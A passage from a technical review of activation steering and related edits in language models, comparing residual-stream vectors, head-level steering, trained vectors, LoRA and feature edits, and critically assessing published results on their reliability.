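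Cheng and colleagues also traced how such a vector takes effect after it is added to the residual stream. They steered refusal in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and estimated the importance of every connection between later components. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% in the models where they ran that check. The effect therefore depends on particular connections, but 10% of the connections is still 900 in the smallest model and about 16,000 in the largest. That is too many to edit one by one, which is a practical argument for using the single vector.

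Almost none of the most important connections led into the queries and keys that set attention weights. Freezing all attention weights reduced the success of steering by only 8.83%. The formula for a head suggests why. If the same vector $s$ enters the stream at every position and the attention weights stay fixed, then, ignoring normalisation,

$$\sum_{j} A_{ij} W_V^h (x_j + s) = z_h + W_V^h s$$

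because the weights sum to one. Each head passes on a fixed transformation of $s$, wherever it attends. A vector of this kind therefore suits a behaviour that should change everywhere, such as tone, better than one that requires the model to look at a different word.

An edit to the residual stream reaches all later heads and MLP layers. It can cause side effects through any of them that read the edited direction, so it needs the same checks as the edits in the last section.

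### Steering a large share of the heads

A researcher can also keep the edit at the heads and simply use many more of them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, did this to shorten the long working that reasoning models write before they answer. Their method, CREST, labels a step of the working as a detour if it contains a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". It ranks heads by how well a probe on their output recognises such steps, and averages each selected head's output over them to get a vector $v$. After every step, it removes that direction from the head's output $x$ and restores the original length:

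$$\hat x = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert x - (x\cdot v)v\rVert}\,\big(x - (x\cdot v)v\big)$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, an output of (3, 4) first becomes (0, 4) and then (0, 5). The intervention has no strength parameter, so the number of heads is the only thing to tune.

Zhang and colleagues compared steering different shares of the heads in only two models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Steering about 38% of the heads worked best in both. They chose this share using competition problems from 2022 to 2024, which are also in their test sets, so it is a reasonable starting point for similar models but not a general rule.

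The savings in length are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. On four mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 31–34% fewer tokens, with accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. The largest gain in accuracy was the smaller model's, from 72.5% to 90.0% on one test. The scores on that test are consistent with a set of 40 problems, which would make the gain seven more correct answers. For the same model on the 2025 competition problems, accuracy rises from 20.0% to 30.0% in one of the paper's tables and from 17.0% to 20.3% in another.

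CREST also did better than SEAL, an earlier method that shifts the hidden state without selecting heads. The 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate and used fewer tokens with CREST on all four tests. This is some evidence that making a wide edit at the heads, rather than in the hidden state, can help, although the two methods also differ in how they construct and apply their vectors. But steering isn't always the best way to save tokens. A method that stops the model once its answers become consistent reached 89.0% for the smaller model on MATH500 with 3,267 tokens, compared with 84.8% and 4,106 tokens for CREST.

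As a control, Zhang and colleagues edited the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes, which hardly changed the number of steps. Random heads from the same layers as the selected heads would have been a stricter control, because the lowest-ranked heads may be mostly in early layers.

### Trained vectors

One can also train a vector instead of computing it from averages. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added a vector $s_\ell$ to the stream at the output of layer $\ell$ and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and keeping all the model's weights frozen. Earlier work had found that training one such vector per layer could match full fine-tuning. In a model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream, this requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of billions.

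Sinii and colleagues trained vectors one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most layers gave some improvement, and many recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning, but none matched vectors at all layers when the models sampled their answers. The vectors also differed from one another, since the effect of an early vector, once it reached a later layer, was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there. Success at a given layer therefore doesn't show that the model normally does its reasoning at that layer, much as Wang and Veitch found for single heads.

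Part of the gain comes from the first word of the answer. The vector at Qwen's last layer mainly makes the answer begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step". It is therefore worth comparing even a trained edit with a short change to the prompt.

Sinii and colleagues also looked for the heads that pass on the vector from the second-to-last layer, after which only the final layer remains. In Llama, letting the vector skip the final layer's attention kept about 70% of the gain. No single head accounted for the rest, which suggests that several heads work together. In Qwen, feeding the vector into the values of one head closed the corresponding gap.

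The heads may not be necessary in either model. New vectors trained at a point after the attention step, where none of that layer's heads could use them, worked as well as the originals. Even Qwen's single head may only have turned the vector in a useful direction, and training could find that direction without the head.

Trained vectors need to be retested when used on another model. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but only 28% carried over in the opposite direction. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

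### Low-rank fine-tuning and edits to learned features

A fixed vector pushes the same way on every input. *Low-rank fine-tuning*, often called LoRA, can make the change depend on the input. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W \leftarrow W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $BA$ has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. For an input $x$, the change is $BAx$, which is zero when $x$ has no component along the rows of $A$. Training can therefore, in principle, correct one kind of case without affecting another.

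This flexibility requires training examples and many forward and backward passes. Merging $BA$ into $W$ after training lets the edited model run as fast as before. The change then applies to every prompt, including kinds of prompt absent from training, and one cannot switch it off for a single token, as one can with a steering vector. Testing on general benchmarks and for the opposite behaviour is therefore more important than it is with a steering vector.

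Another option is to edit a feature of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder approximates the stream as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each multiplied by an activation $f_i$. To set feature $i$ to a chosen value $c$, one adds only the difference:

$$h \leftarrow h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

To switch off a feature with activation 2, the edit subtracts $2d_i$. It leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error unchanged. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this edit does nothing when the feature already has the chosen value. It requires a trained autoencoder for the layer, and a feature's label may describe only part of how later layers use the feature.

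### A wrong sign written by many layers

Finding where a model produces a behaviour does not always show where to intervene to change it. In *Does localization inform editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and found that the layers it identified for a fact did not predict where an edit to the weights would succeed. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied the same question for activations instead of weights, and for arithmetic instead of facts.

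Agarwal and colleagues studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then continues correctly from the mistake. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B gives a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong sign. Five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters worked out 4-by-4 determinants and integrals that require integration by parts. The researchers collected 3,253 solutions, correct and incorrect, and used 1,000 of them to choose the layers and set the thresholds for success. They fixed these choices publicly before testing the other 2,253.

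For each solution, they replayed the model's text up to the sign and measured the *lead*, the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70–100% of errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits, depending on the model and task.

#### Heads and MLP layers

No attention head tested had much influence on held-out errors. For Qwen, removing the strongest of 12 candidate heads lowered the lead by an average of 0.17 logits on 147 determinant errors and flipped no signs. Removing the component that distinguishes the two signs from the outputs of five late MLP layers lowered the lead by 2.52 logits and flipped 24 signs, while random sets of five layers flipped an average of 2.1. The head's effect on the lead was under 7% of the MLP layers' joint effect.

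This rules out a dominant head among those tested. The candidates came from late layers, and the researchers removed each one only at the position just before the sign. Heads in earlier layers that bring information about the matrix or the integral to that position could still matter a great deal.

The effect was spread across the MLP layers. In every model except Llama-3.3-70B, removing the sign component from any one layer changed the held-out lead by less than 0.7 logits. In Llama, the most influential layer accounted for 3.46 logits on integrals and five layers together for 7.09, about half of the average lead of 14.61.

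#### Subtracting the sign direction

To find the direction, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the row of the unembedding matrix for "+" from the row for "−", scaled the result to match the model's final normalisation and gave it length 1. They then edited the outputs $m$ of two late MLP layers in each model:

$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(m\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the layer's contribution along the direction, and at $\alpha = 3$ it reverses and doubles it, so a layer that wrote 2 units towards minus now writes 4 units towards plus.

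At this highest dose, the edit flipped 13 of 14 held-out integration errors in which Llama had written a minus. It flipped 8 of 12 on the earlier set. The table combines both sets.

| Model | Wrong minus flipped, determinants | Wrong minus flipped, integrals | Correct minus broken, determinants | Correct minus broken, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 131 of 138 | 24 of 24 |
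| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | 92 of 147 | 86 of 114 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | 74 of 126 | 64 of 175 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 50 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | 2 of 176 | 0 of 130 |

A random direction of the same size flipped one of the 923 errors, so the effect depends on the direction. But the last two columns show that the edit removes minus signs whether or not they are correct. In Llama it breaks nearly every correct minus sign and leaves all 118 correct plus signs unchanged. It would improve the model's mathematics only if something else first identified which minus signs were wrong.

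This follows largely from how they built the direction. The model compares the two signs by reading exactly this direction from the final residual stream, so applying the formula to the whole final stream with $\alpha = 2$ would reverse the lead in every case, in any of these models, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The result is informative because it shows how much of the lead passes through the two edited layers.

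#### Why Phi-4 resists

In Phi-4 the same edit flipped 5 of 122 held-out determinant errors and 3 of 68 integration errors, although the model's decision was among the latest of the five by depth. On the held-out integrals, the edit lowered the lead by about 15 logits, less than the average starting lead of about 22. The corresponding reduction in Llama was about 21 logits, more than the starting lead of about 15.

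About 15 of Phi's MLP layers write the sign. The two edited layers supply only 19% of the MLP layers' direct support for the written sign on determinants and 26% on integrals. Even when Agarwal and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top 15 layers with averages, the lead on determinants fell by only 1.34 logits, compared with a median lead of 17.8. A dose of 12 at a single layer flipped 29 of 40 integration errors, but it did so by applying a push larger than the largest lead in the set.

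Agarwal and colleagues conclude that localisation doesn't imply steerability. But their measure of localisation is coarse, because "the last quarter of the layers" covers ten of Phi's 40. In the layer-by-layer profile, Phi's support is spread over many of those ten, and removing the five selected layers had less effect than removing random ones. Phi is therefore better evidence that a late decision can be spread over many layers than that a concentrated one can be hard to edit.

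They also propose that layers which always push towards minus are easier to steer than layers which amplify whichever sign is ahead. Their results don't fit this well. Llama's last layers are the clearest example of amplifying and Qwen's are the clearest example of always pushing towards minus, yet the edit flips a larger share of errors in Llama on both tasks. The size of the push relative to the lead better explains the contrast between Llama and Phi.

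#### What the flips don't establish

A flip here means only that a different sign became more probable at one position in replayed text, not that the model went on to reach the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues could not score free generation at scale because full solutions were about 4,000 characters long and, at high doses, often ended without a readable answer.

Some groups are very small. With 13 of 14 flipped, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to nearly 100%. The steering tests also left out errors whose lead peaked in the first few layers, including 64 of Qwen's. Nine of Llama's 42 flips on determinants changed a correct sign to a wrong one, because the solution's error was elsewhere or the edit hit a sign that was already right.

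A difference of means between correct and incorrect runs would not have solved the problem at these layers. Copying the average output from correct runs into incorrect ones repaired almost nothing in the two models tested. In Llama, this was the result once the runs were matched for the sign they had written. The layers' output seems to be much the same whether the sign is right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues suggest low-rank fine-tuning of the selected layers as the next step, but they have not tried it.

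### How far steering can be relied on

Studies of one or two models can make steering look more dependable than it is. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one vector could replace the worked examples that normally teach a model a task. It covered up to 36 models from 14 families and 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word.

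A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of the top-ranked heads. Adding it to the residual stream at one layer combines many heads' contributions into a single edit. A *task vector* is the value of the whole residual stream at one position, taken from a prompt with examples. It replaces the stream at one position without separating out individual heads. The table shows how often each method recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

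| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Da Silva and colleagues searched over the layer, the strength and the number of heads, and kept the best result on the same 50 test words. The figures in the second row are therefore optimistic, but the vector still fell short of 90% in almost half of the cases.

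The best number of heads varied widely. Several tasks worked best with few heads, but translation out of English improved with 64 or 128. For capitals in Mistral-7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and results kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Someone who stopped searching at 16 heads would have concluded that this model can't be steered on the task.

Comparisons with simpler methods are mixed. Da Silva and colleagues cite two studies of steering with autoencoder features. In a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, it did worse than simple baselines such as prompting, and in a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues, it had unpredictable effects and harmed general abilities. But Cheng and colleagues cite recent trained vectors that compete with both prompting and fine-tuning. The poor results therefore seem to come more from particular ways of finding a vector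 than from adding one to the stream.

The test can also mislead. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If a vector towards "expected" controls the judgement, it should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected".

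Steering mostly favoured the original letter. Under the original assignment of letters to labels, it shifted the score by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, it still shifted the score towards the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the intended labels ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Steering only selected heads, as in inference-time intervention, gave the same pattern in all three models tested, so this narrower edit didn't avoid the problem. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the labels.

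Gao and colleagues also compared multiple-choice scores with free answers in two Llama-2 models. A refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score considerably without increasing refusal in free answers. For sycophancy, the multiple-choice score fell slightly but free answers became more sycophantic.

### Choosing an intervention

The table starts from the head profile and the tests in which the top heads are removed or restored together. The last section's comparison with a written instruction is also needed for every row. The suggested order is a judgement based on the experiments so far, because no study has compared all these options on the same behaviours.

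| Head profile | Removing and restoring the top heads | Likely cause | First intervention to try | Control to run | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the prompts give unrelated profiles | No different from random heads | Too little signal | None; improve the contrast pairs and add prompts | Correlation between fresh halves | It stays near zero, so the profile can't guide the choice |
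| A few heads stand out | Ten heads remove at least half and restore at least half | A concentrated behaviour | Add a difference of means at those heads | The same edit at random heads from the same layers | Random heads or a residual-stream vector work as well |
| Flat when heads are removed singly | Restoring takes few heads, removing takes many | Heads that cover for one another | Steer the small set to produce the behaviour; remove a direction at every layer to suppress it | Long free answers, to see whether the behaviour returns | Other components keep bringing it back |
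| Flat and similar in every prompt format | Both effects rise slowly with the number of heads | Many heads writing along one direction | Add or remove that direction in the residual stream, then try a large share of heads | A random direction of equal length, and reassigned answer letters | Fluency fails before the behaviour changes |
| Different heads for each format | Heads chosen on one format fail on another | Several mechanisms | One vector per format, or low-rank fine-tuning | Formats left out of the fitting | Each new format needs a new edit |
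| Flat, with large effects in MLP layers | Heads do little, MLP layers do much | MLP layers write the answer | Edit a direction in those layers' outputs | The same edit on correct answers and at other layers | It breaks as many correct answers as it repairs |
| Any profile, but a fixed vector changes right and wrong cases alike | Any result | The right change depends on the input | Low-rank fine-tuning | The training examples placed in the prompt, and general benchmarks | Gains vanish on new prompts or other abilities suffer |
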